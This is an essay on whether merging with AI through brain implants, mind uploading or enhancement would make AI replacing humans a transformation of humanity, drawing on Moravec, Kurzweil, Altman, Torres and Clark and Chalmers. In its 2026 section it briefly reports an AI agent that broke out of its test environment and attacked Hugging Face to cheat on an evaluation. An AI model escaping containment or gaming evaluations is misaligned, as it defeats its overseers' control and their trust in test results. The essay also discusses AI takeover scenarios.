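# Merging with AI: whether brain interfaces, mind uploading and enhancement would make AI replacement a transformation of humanity

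## What merging with AI means and who proposes it

Merging with AI means any process by which a human mind and an AI become one system or one kind of being. People have proposed three ways to do this: linking a living brain to AI, copying a brain into a computer, and enhancing a biological mind. Roboticists and futurists have discussed the idea since the 1980s, and its supporters now include people who run AI and brain-implant companies.

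Merging with AI bears on AI risk because many people worry that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work, could end up running the world in place of people. Supporters of merger answer that people will by then have become continuous with AI, so a future without humans as they now are would be a transformation of humanity rather than its loss. How reassuring this is depends a good deal on which of the many kinds of merger they have in mind.

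### Three routes

Linking a living brain to AI requires a brain-computer interface, a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, or that stimulates the brain to put information in. *The Merge*, Vance's 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, follows Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down in a 2016 accident and for eight years worked a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. A surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads studded with electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and a device the size of a quarter sends them wirelessly to a computer, so Arbaugh can move a cursor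 by thinking about where it should go. Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" and writes of AI "fused right into his brain". That overstates what the implant does. It carries signals out of the brain to move a cursor, and no AI takes over any of Arbaugh's thinking.

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, not only its outward behavior. A chatbot trained to imitate someone's letters would not qualify, however good the imitation. Mind uploading means using an emulation of a person's brain with the aim that the person continues in the computer. Nobody has uploaded a person, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a hypothetical upload in *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from his book *Mind Children*.

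In Moravec's scenario, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer program, one layer at a time, while the patient is awake. The surgeon places a hand containing microscopic instruments on the brain's surface, maps the chemistry of the top few millimeters and records the pulses passing among the neurons there. It uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer, then runs the program on the same inputs that the living tissue receives. The surgeon and patient compare the outputs and adjust the program until they nearly match. The patient can then hold down a button that makes electrodes override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the old body dies and the surgeon connects the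 program to a new body.

Philosophers use the term gradual replacement for this kind of procedure, which exchanges a brain's parts for artificial ones a few at a time while the person goes on functioning. Moravec allowed that less gradual methods were conceivable. One would be to preserve a brain at death and later base the emulation on its connectome, a complete map of its neurons and their connections. Some people are already arranging to be uploaded after death. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies, according to Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

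The remaining route leaves the mind in living tissue and improves it. Cognitive enhancement raises memory, reasoning or other mental abilities above what a healthy person would have without it, and radical enhancement takes them far beyond what any human has had. Moravec's example was genetic engineering, in which successive generations of people would be designed with mathematics and computer simulation, as engineers design airplanes, to have better brains and metabolisms suited to living in space. He thought a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computer components of 1989 already switched billions of times. He also wanted to know whether "you and I, personally" could take part, and redesigning our descendants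 would improve other people instead.

A genetically enhanced person need not contain any AI, so this route counts as merger only in a loose sense, as a way for biological people to become the same sort of being as the machines, or at least their equals. The routes also overlap. An implant that gave a healthy person a better memory would be both an interface and an enhancement. Moravec's uploaded patient starts on enhancement almost immediately, turning up a speed control until thought runs a thousand times faster, then delaying the onset of boredom, then enlarging short-term and long-term memory. Later the uploaded minds trade memories until each consists mostly of other people's experiences. Moravec's proposal was the earliest of these, and he did not expect the resulting beings to be individual people in the ordinary sense. At that point, he wrote, "concepts of life, death, and identity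 will lose their present meaning".

### From Moravec to Altman

Moravec was motivated partly by envy. If machines were going to explore the universe, Moravec thought it would be disappointing to spend a long human life listening to them explain their discoveries "in baby-talk", and wanted people to participate fully. The retina does work that would take a computer about a billion instructions per second. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000, a compromise between how many times more neurons the brain has than the retina and how many times larger it is by volume. This gave about 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, so Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The calculation covers only computing power, not how soon anyone could build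 the surgeon's scanning hand. According to its reviewer, Easton (1997), in *Moravec's Mind Age*, *Mind Children* put the transfer of minds into computers about 50 years off.

The most widely quoted dates for merging with AI come from Ray Kurzweil, an AI researcher and futurist. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The 2029 date goes back to 1999, when he tied human-level AI to machines capable of a trillion operations per second (Orf 2026, *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article). His later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

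Musk has pursued merging more through his company, Neuralink, than through writing. Vance, who has reported on Neuralink since 2018, presents Musk as believing in a future where humans and machines become one, and describes Arbaugh's implant as an early and very limited version of what Musk hopes to build.

Altman has said the most about merging, and his wording has changed over the years. In a 2016 interview with The New Yorker, which Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes, he said that the merge had begun and was "our best scenario", because without one "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He said "I'd love that" of the "full-on-crazy version", in which people would have their brains uploaded into the cloud.

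Altman gave the fullest statement a year later in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger of humans and machines between 2025 and 2075, and argued that it was already under way, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He also argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can have what both want, and that humans and superhuman AI would be two such species. He therefore thought it better to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was for humans to serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade out. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

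The post is vague about what a merge is. It could mean electrodes in the brain, Altman wrote, "or we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". These are very different, and it is hard to see how the second would turn two species into one. In a reply that appeared the same day, *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) pointed out that the singularity traditionally meant machines would at some point improve so fast that predicting the future would become pointless. Altman's merge has human intelligence speeding up too, which "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them", an assumption the older idea does not support.

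By 2025 Altman's tone was milder. His post *The Gentle Singularity* does not mention enslavement and presents merging as something a person might opt into. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He suggested that high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might follow a breakthrough in materials science by about 2035, and he expected many people to go on living much as before while "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'".

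### The idea in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*, Altman is a co-founder and the company raised $252 million in its seed round.

In July Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk wrote much the same on X, in response to a post about recent AI advances. In one of these, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was premature to announce the singularity, because people had given the agent its task and OpenAI was able to shut it down. These remarks are about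 what machines can now do and are not evidence that anyone has merged with one, though people often make the two claims together.

Kurzweil joined the neurotechnology company Subsense as an adviser in September. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense wants to avoid surgery by having users inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then direct the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up.

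The subject has also reached general readers. LIFE returned to print this autumn with a 250-page debut issue, which Katz (2026) described in *Life Magazine Returns 2 Years After Announced Revival*. The revived magazine ran a cover story on Arbaugh, in which Vance defines the Merge as the moment when "flesh and machine, human intelligence and artificial intelligence, become one".

On May 1, 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them", which sounds like the opposite of his earlier position. Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, compared this statement with the 2016 interview and the 2017 post and concluded that Altman's plans would in fact replace people. Truthdig's article goes further and calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", arguing that uploaded people would no longer be *Homo sapiens*.

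Truthdig's article overstates Altman's view when it says he believes AI and digital people will enslave everyone who declines to merge. In 2016 Altman said that without any merge, either humans would enslave AI or AI would enslave humans, and the 2025 post describes a future in which many people carry on with ordinary lives. But the critics are right that Altman is interested in uploading, which he said he would love and has signed up for. The disagreement is over what "replace" covers, and the May statement does not settle it, because someone who believes that an uploaded person is still the same person can sincerely say that nobody is being replaced.

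### A forecast and a reason not to mourn

People use the idea of merger in two ways, often together. One is as a forecast. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also expects an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". It treats this fusion as one of the breakthroughs that people will need to keep their collective grasp on the world, which is a version of the claim that merging protects people from AI.

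The other use is evaluative. If humans turn into AI, the argument goes, the end of humans as they now are is no tragedy. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, a phrase Torres quotes. Torres also spells out a comparison that seems to lie behind such views. One human generation replaces another roughly every thirty years, and no one finds this a problem, so if people and AI systems are fundamentally alike, a handover to AI would be one more change of generation. Torres reconstructs this argument in order to attack it, and the reconstruction relies on remarks in which Altman only likened human minds to language models.

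In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a November collection of views on the singularity, Kurzweil says of machine intelligence that "it did not come from Mars" and that building it is "a way of us expanding who we are". On that view, AI is already an extension of humanity, even if no one ever gets an implant. The philosopher Susan Schneider takes the other side in the same collection, warning that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. If Schneider is right, Kurzweil's forecast could come true, with every human choosing to merge, and people would still have died in the process.

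## The argument that replacement would be transformation and not loss

Supporters of merger seldom write their argument out step by step, and they disagree about what exactly would carry on. The version that offers living people the most comfort has five premises:

1. Timing: merging with AI becomes possible before AI surpasses humans, or while it is doing so.
2. Preservation: each step toward merger keeps what matters in the person who takes it.
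3. Accumulation: steps that each keep what matters also keep it when someone takes all of them.
4. Inheritance: the beings who come to run the world are merged humans, and not AIs built separately.
5. Scope: enough people take part for humanity to be what continues.

If all five are true, a future without humans as they now are would be a transformation of humanity and not its loss. "What matters" is deliberately left open. For some people it is consciousness, for others memory and character, and for others being alive next year.

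### What goes wrong without each premise

Even if the transformation argument is sound, it does not cover an AI takeover that comes before any merger. If AI surpasses humans while merger is still a research project and then takes over, it would be taking the world from ordinary humans. That they might have merged with it later would not make their loss a transformation.

On Kurzweil's own schedule, AI would be ahead of people for between one and ten years before anyone merged with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects AI to pass a strict Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges exchanging text with it could not tell it from a person. He adds that an AI at that level would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. He expects the first links between the cloud and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, in the 2030s.

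If merging did not preserve personal identity, merged beings might run the world well, but the people who chose to merge would not be among them. If Moravec's robot surgeon produced a program that only resembled the patient, the patient would have died during the operation.

Accumulation is a separate premise because a long series of changes could amount to a loss even if no single change does. *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves*, an online essay, works through such a series. Someone with an artificial joint or heart is still human, and someone with an artificial memory probably is too. The answer is less obvious for someone who also has constant AI assistance, regulated emotions, edited genes and a lifespan of centuries. The essay argues that "No single modification ends humanity. The accumulated transformation may." People would have good reasons for every upgrade, such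 as their health, their children's prospects or keeping up with colleagues. If the accumulation premise is false, they could make only sensible choices and still bring about what the essay calls "a strange form of extinction".

If people merge with AI and remain themselves, but separately built AIs still outclass them, the merged humans might live well, but only as long as those AIs allow it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sorts outcomes by whether humans survive biologically, whether civilization keeps enough capacity to function, and whether people keep meaningful agency. Merged humans in this position would have lost that agency, even if they were all alive. Without inheritance, then, the argument shows at most that humans would survive.

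The scope of a merger is easy to overlook because people who talk about merging tend to say "we" without saying who that includes. Altman does include everyone. According to Truthdig, he told The New Yorker this year that winning means "people crazy uplevel" and the science-fiction future "comes true for all of us". If only some people merged, the argument might be true of them and of nobody else.

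### Descendants and survivors

Besides uploading, in which a person survives, Moravec has also defended the idea of machines succeeding humanity without anyone surviving. In *Mind Children*, he foresaw a future in which "the tide of cultural change" has carried humans off and their artificial offspring have taken their place. A decade later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, he accepted that robots could "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it did other people because he thought of the robots as "our progeny". He recommended giving them every advantage and then bowing out "when we can no longer contribute". Before that, "tame" superintelligences could look after humans in a comfortable retirement for a while, but the future would belong to "wild" ones beyond human control.

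Moravec's account does not require anyone to merge with machines. It therefore does not need the premises about timing, preservation, accumulation and scope, and its heirs are the separately built AIs that the inheritance premise excludes. Moravec relies instead on a single claim, that the machines are our children. In the same synopsis he also calls them "ourselves in more potent form", which is a different claim, because a daughter who is stronger than her mother is still a different person.

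Only Kurzweil's version needs all five premises, because in it the same people live on. He expects to expand living brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so that AI becomes "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. He writes that by the time these links exist, the nonbiological parts of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, and that by 2045 the expansion will be many millions-fold. The original brain would then supply less than a millionth of the whole, and someone else might reasonably describe the result as an AI with a small piece of a person attached. Kurzweil's version works only if the result would still be the same person, and he devotes a chapter, "Who Am I?", to questions of identity.

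The argument also has an evolutionary version, in which species have always changed and humans are no exception. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and humans with their technology, and he places us near the end of the fourth. In the fifth, people merge with their machines, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. On this view, the end of present-day humans would be one more stage in a long process.

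A species can disappear by gradually turning into another one or by losing out to a competitor, and both are evolution. Moravec had competition in mind when he wrote that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race". An evolutionary account fits a peaceful merger and a massacre equally well, so it doesn't help us decide whether either would be a loss.

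Whether the beings of the future would be ourselves or only our descendants changes the conclusion. If they are ourselves, nobody has died, and a person can look forward to the change as they look forward to next year. If they are only our descendants, everyone alive today is dead, though there is some consolation in the world not being empty. Most parents would much rather their children outlived them, but having children does not make a parent's death any less of a loss.

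The comparison with human generations, which Torres reconstructed to attack it, has the same problem. People accept that one generation replaces another because the older one was going to die anyway and nobody killed them to make room. If a government killed everyone over fifty, the survival of the young would not justify it.

It is possible to value AI successors and still think that something would be lost if they replaced us. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction, but they also discuss artificial successors as a fallback in case some severe threat ends humanity anyway. In his reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) traces the idea that AI successors might be desirable to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky.

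In the 2016 interview, as Torres quotes it, Altman said that "We need to level up humans" because "our descendants" will either conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness forever. The humans who are upgraded and the descendants who conquer the galaxy may not be the same people. This difference matters most when someone objects that AI could take over before anyone merges with it. Kurzweil's version of the argument has no answer to this objection. Moravec's argument that the AIs would still be our children offers a reply, but people would have to accept their own deaths.

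### Words that change their meaning

Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, without clear agreement on its meaning. Torres (2025) similarly notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that the various meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. The word "we" causes the same difficulty in arguments for merger.

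"We will merge with AI" could be true of the species without being true of most people, just as "we walked on the Moon" is true although only twelve people have done it. Anyone who had heard it as a promise about their own life would then be disappointed. The fate of a species can differ from the fate of its members. If every living person uploaded and survived, *Homo sapiens* would end without anyone dying. If a plague killed all but ten thousand people, the species would still survive. For a related reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the end of a biological species from the destruction of humanity's future potential. It argues that anyone who wants to count successors as preserving that potential needs to define continuity first.

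Another mistake is to infer that nothing of value is lost because the boundary between humans and machines is blurred. Kurzweil, in *Reinventing humanity*, expects merger to produce a world with "no distinction between the biological and the mechanical". Even if this is right, and nobody can say at which upgrade a person stops being human, the person at the end may lack something of value that the person at the beginning had. There is no exact minute at which day turns into night, yet noon and midnight are very different. A blurred boundary makes some cases in the middle hard to classify, but it doesn't settle how much the two ends differ or whether the difference is for the better. The distinction would also disappear if machines had replaced everyone, since there would be no humans left to compare them with.

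Strad, a recent graduate who finds the idea of merger comforting, made the popular form of this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Strad wrote that a gradual merge "gives a perception" that humans are evolving and not being replaced, but that the difference between the two "could seem trivial given a long enough time frame". This fairly describes how slow change feels, but it does not settle whether anything has been lost, and people living through the change may be badly placed to judge that. Critics can make the reverse mistake of treating the strangeness of the final result as proof that the first memory implant would do harm.

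People also treat a forecast of replacement as a justification for it. Moravec called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, and a few sentences later said that it "behooves us" to help them. Everyone will eventually die, but no one concludes from this that death is not a loss or that we should hasten it. Moravec also did not always treat the future as settled. In *Mind Children* he wrote that humans, unlike natural selection, can see a little way ahead and choose their goals. If so, they could choose not to be replaced.

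A forecast can also put pressure on people to upgrade. Torres quotes Kurzweil as saying that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If that is true, it gives individuals a reason to upgrade, as a flood gives them a reason to leave home, but it is not evidence that the upgraded world would be good.

Much of the case for merger compares it with something worse. Altman called merger the "best-case scenario", and the other scenarios he considered were conflict and enslavement. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that the upheaval of merging is preferable to organizing "a managed decline of the human species". These may be sensible preferences, but the better option can still involve loss, as when someone has a gangrenous leg amputated. The comparison also depends on which options are included, and both sources omit the options of not building superhuman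 AI or building it much later.

### A thousand uploads

Suppose a thousand people upload themselves and the procedure works perfectly. Each of them is still conscious and still the same person after the upload and after every later enhancement. No separately built AI matches them. Then a pandemic kills everyone else, more than eight billion people. This case meets the conditions of timing, preservation, accumulation and inheritance, but not scope.

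On Moravec's version, there is little to regret because humanity has heirs who speak its languages and remember its history. On the evolutionary version, a lineage has passed through a bottleneck, as lineages sometimes do. On Kurzweil's version, the same people were supposed to live on, but only about one in eight million has.

Suppose each upload then makes eight million copies of itself. There are eight billion minds again, all of human origin, but nobody who died in the pandemic has come back. This outcome is better than one in which the thousand die too, and someone who cares mostly about civilization continuing may think it much better. It would still be by far the worst thing that had ever happened. Nobody can say exactly how many people would be enough to satisfy the scope premise, but a thousand is clearly too few.

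In a second version of the story, there is no pandemic. The other eight billion people turn down uploading, live comfortably to old age and choose not to have children. A century or so later the world contains the same thousand uploads and no biological humans, but hardly anyone would call it the same catastrophe. Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the state of no longer existing. The two versions end in the same state, and nearly all the difference between them lies in the process. This suggests that the scope premise is incomplete, because it covers only who takes part. A supporter of merger also needs to say what happens to everyone who doesn't.

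### Extinction under another name

Torres thinks merger would be extinction even if everyone took part. Altman wants humans and superhuman AI to form one team. Torres writes in Truthdig that this amounts to saying "the only way for humanity to avoid extinction is to go extinct". Torres reasons that the AI cannot become a biological human, so the humans must become digital. Digital people would be a new species, and *Homo sapiens* would be gone.

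The first step is weaker than Torres allows, since Altman's post also counted electrodes and friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging. But if the merge means uploading everyone, Torres is right that the species would end. Whether this would be a loss depends on why humans matter. Lavazza and Vilaça value humans "as sentient, conscious and rational entities", and a successful upload would be all of these. A supporter of Kurzweil's version can therefore agree that *Homo sapiens* would be extinct but deny that anyone had died. To show that something was lost, Torres needs to argue either that being a biological human is valuable in itself or that people would not survive being uploaded.

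Torres argues in The Nation that uploaded people would have no bodies and could share memories and personality traits at the click of a button. Torres expects the boundaries between individuals to dissolve until everyone has melted into "a giant amorphous digital hive mind". This challenges the accumulation premise and is a stronger objection than the one about species. Moravec predicted something very similar for his own uploads, and approved of it. But Torres is speculating about how people would use an ability that nobody has, and uploads that could share their memories could presumably also keep them private.

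Torres calls the view they oppose pro-extinctionism, meaning the belief that humans ought to die out and be replaced by posthumans of some kind. The label fits Moravec's position in *Robot*, that humans should bow out. It fits Kurzweil only if he is wrong that people would survive the process, and the two sides disagree about whether he is.

Transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, reply that refusing all change also harms people, because aging and disease kill tens of millions every year. Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that a person's genes usually live on in relatives, while "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us." Although *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* talks of extinction, it agrees that disease, aging and disability "are not sacred" and that nobody has a duty to preserve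 every weakness evolution left us.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep humans exactly as they are, but Torres does not want that. Their article mentions pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and it supports technologies that improve the human condition. The harm done by aging counts in favor of merger only if merging would save people whom medicine could not. Suppose a dying woman wants to upload. A ban on uploading would deprive her of her life if she would live on in the computer, but only of a false hope if the computer would just contain a likeness of her. The transhumanist reply therefore depends on preservation just as much as the original argument does.

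Merging might also have unwilling victims. Hyperdimensional's essay supports merging and expresses the hope that people will be able to opt out for medical, family or religious reasons, but its greatest worry is that this may not be possible.

Torres accepts that people have been merging with technology since *Homo habilis* made stone tools. Their objection therefore depends on a line between technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" and those that would turn people into something completely different. Torres is confident that uploading is the second kind, but does not say where the line is.

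## Whether humans are already cyborgs

If people have already merged with machines, the timing premise is true and there is no race with AI left to lose. Altman made this claim in his 2017 post, and Musk had made it the year before. "We're already a cyborg," Musk said, as TheJournal.ie reported. He reasoned that a person's emails and social media are a partial digital version of them, and that a phone lets its owner answer any question or message millions of people. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, an interview about Neuralink's plans, he called phones, computers and watches a "digital tertiary layer" on top of people's thinking. On this view, an implant would be a faster version of something people already have.

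Altman and Musk describe nearly opposite situations. Musk's phone owner has gained "superpowers", while Altman was complaining about a loss. He wrote that search engines "decide what we think", that he had become extremely addicted to the internet, and that he could "still wistfully remember" when he had an attention span. He also noted that the algorithms optimize for whatever their creators choose. A person whose attention a company has captured is not obviously merging with the company's software, any more than a gambler merges with a slot machine. Musk's version is a more promising case for merging, and two philosophers had already worked out a careful argument for something like it.

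### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that thinking and believing can happen partly outside the body. They start with three people who have to decide whether a shape on a screen will fit into a socket. One rotates the shape in her head. Another can press a button to make the computer rotate it on the screen. The third lives in a "cyberpunk future" and has a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. The implant seems to do part of the thinking, since it does the same job as mental rotation. But the computer does the same job as the implant, and the main difference is that it is outside the skull.

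Players of the computer game Tetris use a button to think. Turning a piece on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000, and players often turn a piece just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers drew a general rule from such cases, now known as the parity principle: if part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. Clark had the principle by March 1995, according to Chalmers's foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*.

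Their main example is about belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind, because the information was available in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so he also had the belief before he looked it up, and part of his mind is outside his head. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical from the skin inward, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

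Not everything that a person could look up counts as something they believe. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

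Clark and Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" gives four criteria for counting information stored outside the brain as a person's belief, but leaves open whether the fourth, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, is necessary. It says the internet is "likely to fail on multiple counts" except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting.

Clark went further in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), arguing that humans have always been cyborgs, even without implants, because human brains are so good at building tools and symbols into their thinking. On this view Musk's claim is true, but a medieval monk with a quill was also a cyborg, so the claim is no evidence that people are turning into AI. Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) uses the word differently, as a political image for feminists who wanted to stop drawing sharp lines between human and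 animal or organism and machine, rather than as a prediction that humans would merge with AI.

### Part of a mind, or only its tool

Menary (2010) collected philosophers' responses to the paper in a book also titled *The Extended Mind*. Two of the most persistent critics, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing being coupled to a mind with being part of one. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They add that marks in a notebook have meaning only because readers agree on what they mean, while thoughts have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

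Clark replies that coupling is supposed to make the notebook part of a larger system that thinks. The notebook need not think by itself, just as no single neuron does. He also points out that some thinking inside the head relies on convention, as when someone solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles and has to know what the overlap stands for. This answers the objection about the pencil, but it doesn't settle when an object belongs to the larger system and when it is merely nearby, so much depends on the four conditions.

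Robert Rupert accepts that people depend heavily on tools, but he defends a position called embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that its supporters deny that parts of a person's surroundings can literally be parts of their mind. Rupert thinks embedded cognition explains everything the extended mind was meant to explain, with less upheaval. He also argues that human memory differs from a notebook in ways that matter to psychologists. For example, people remember words better if they came up with the words themselves, and old associations interfere with new ones, but neither is true of a notebook.

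Clark answers that these are quirks of human memory and not what makes it memory. If Martians stored everything as exactly as a photograph does, we would still say that they remembered things. That seems right, though it makes the dispute look partly like one about how to use words. Clark and Chalmers had said from the start that they were proposing a wider use of "belief" than the ordinary one. Who is right may not matter much for the question of merger, because Clark and Rupert agree that Otto is the one using the notebook, even though they disagree about whether it is part of his mind.

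### A chatbot in place of the notebook

A chatbot can do far more than a notebook, and so can an AI agent, which carries out whole tasks with little supervision. But both meet the four conditions less well than a notebook does.

Some people consult a chatbot before most decisions, and for them it may be as constant as Otto's notebook. Others might ask it about a rash but then plan a holiday without it. They are closer to another case in the 1998 paper, a person who often acts without checking their Filofax. What is written in the Filofax counts less clearly as part of that person's beliefs. A chatbot's maker can also withdraw the model or raise its price, whereas Otto owns his notebook.

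Ease of access is less of a problem. Typing a question takes longer than remembering, but Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and say she still believes what she can retrieve without a struggle. An agent that spends an hour writing a program is different, because its user gets the result of reasoning they never did and may not be able to follow, while Otto gets a line from his notebook that he can use at once in his own reasoning.

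The comparison is weakest on automatic trust. Otto does not check his notebook against other sources, but a sensible person does check a chatbot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a language model, used well, is "consulted, not extended". It instead uses Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders" for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust, and it lists manipulation through the extender among their risks. The people who do meet the trust condition are those who believe whatever the chatbot tells them. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies Otto's case to delusions that people build up together with chatbots. In such cases the chatbot may be part of the believing, but they give little reason to want to merge with AI.

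Clark considers this problem in a paper on generative AI, which *Doom Researching* (2026) summarizes. He argues that AI systems can in principle extend a mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", the habit of checking that what they delegate improves their thinking. This is good advice, but anyone who follows it will trust a chatbot much less automatically than Otto trusts his notebook.

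Most uses of chatbots also lack past endorsement. Otto wrote down the address because he believed it, but a chatbot composes its answer when someone asks, so the user usually has nothing to endorse beforehand. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for this kind of creation, which falls between what a person intends and what an outside process adds. A chatbot that keeps a record of what its user has told it comes closer to meeting the condition. In that case, though, the record resembles Otto's notebook, and the model is more like an assistant who reads to him from it.

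An AI agent may also have goals, which a notebook does not. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could play the notebook's role, and they mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him at tournaments. If they are right, some of John's beliefs may have been in Nell's head, but it doesn't follow that Nell was part of John. She had purposes of her own, and if she had outlived him, she would have been his widow, not a surviving part of him. An AI agent with its own goals is likewise separate from the person it helps. Unlike Nell, who was helping her husband, a popular chatbot serves millions of people on its maker's terms.

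A chatbot's maker can also change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry someone else slipped into his notebook, but they leave the question open. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If chatbots were already part of their users' minds, every update would alter millions of minds at once, mostly without asking them. Anyone who thinks we have merged with our chatbots ought to find this alarming.

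### What happens when the AI is taken away

Clark and Chalmers expected that removing the external part of an extended system would lower its competence, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". Researchers have now tried removing AI from such systems.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment, from the MIT Media Lab. Fifty-four people wrote essays over three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and still showed reduced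 connectivity. Kosmyna and colleagues call this effect an "accumulation of cognitive debt".

The evidence for a debt is thin. In a comment on the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. They also found that the ChatGPT group had more significant connections in one frequency band than the group without help. Lower connectivity, they noted, can reflect a change of strategy or low motivation. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had no help, which is hard to explain if every kind of outside help builds up a debt. It isn't surprising that people struggle to quote sentences they may not have written. The experiment gives some reason to think that people are less involved in an essay when a chatbot helps write it, but it does not show that their brains deteriorated.

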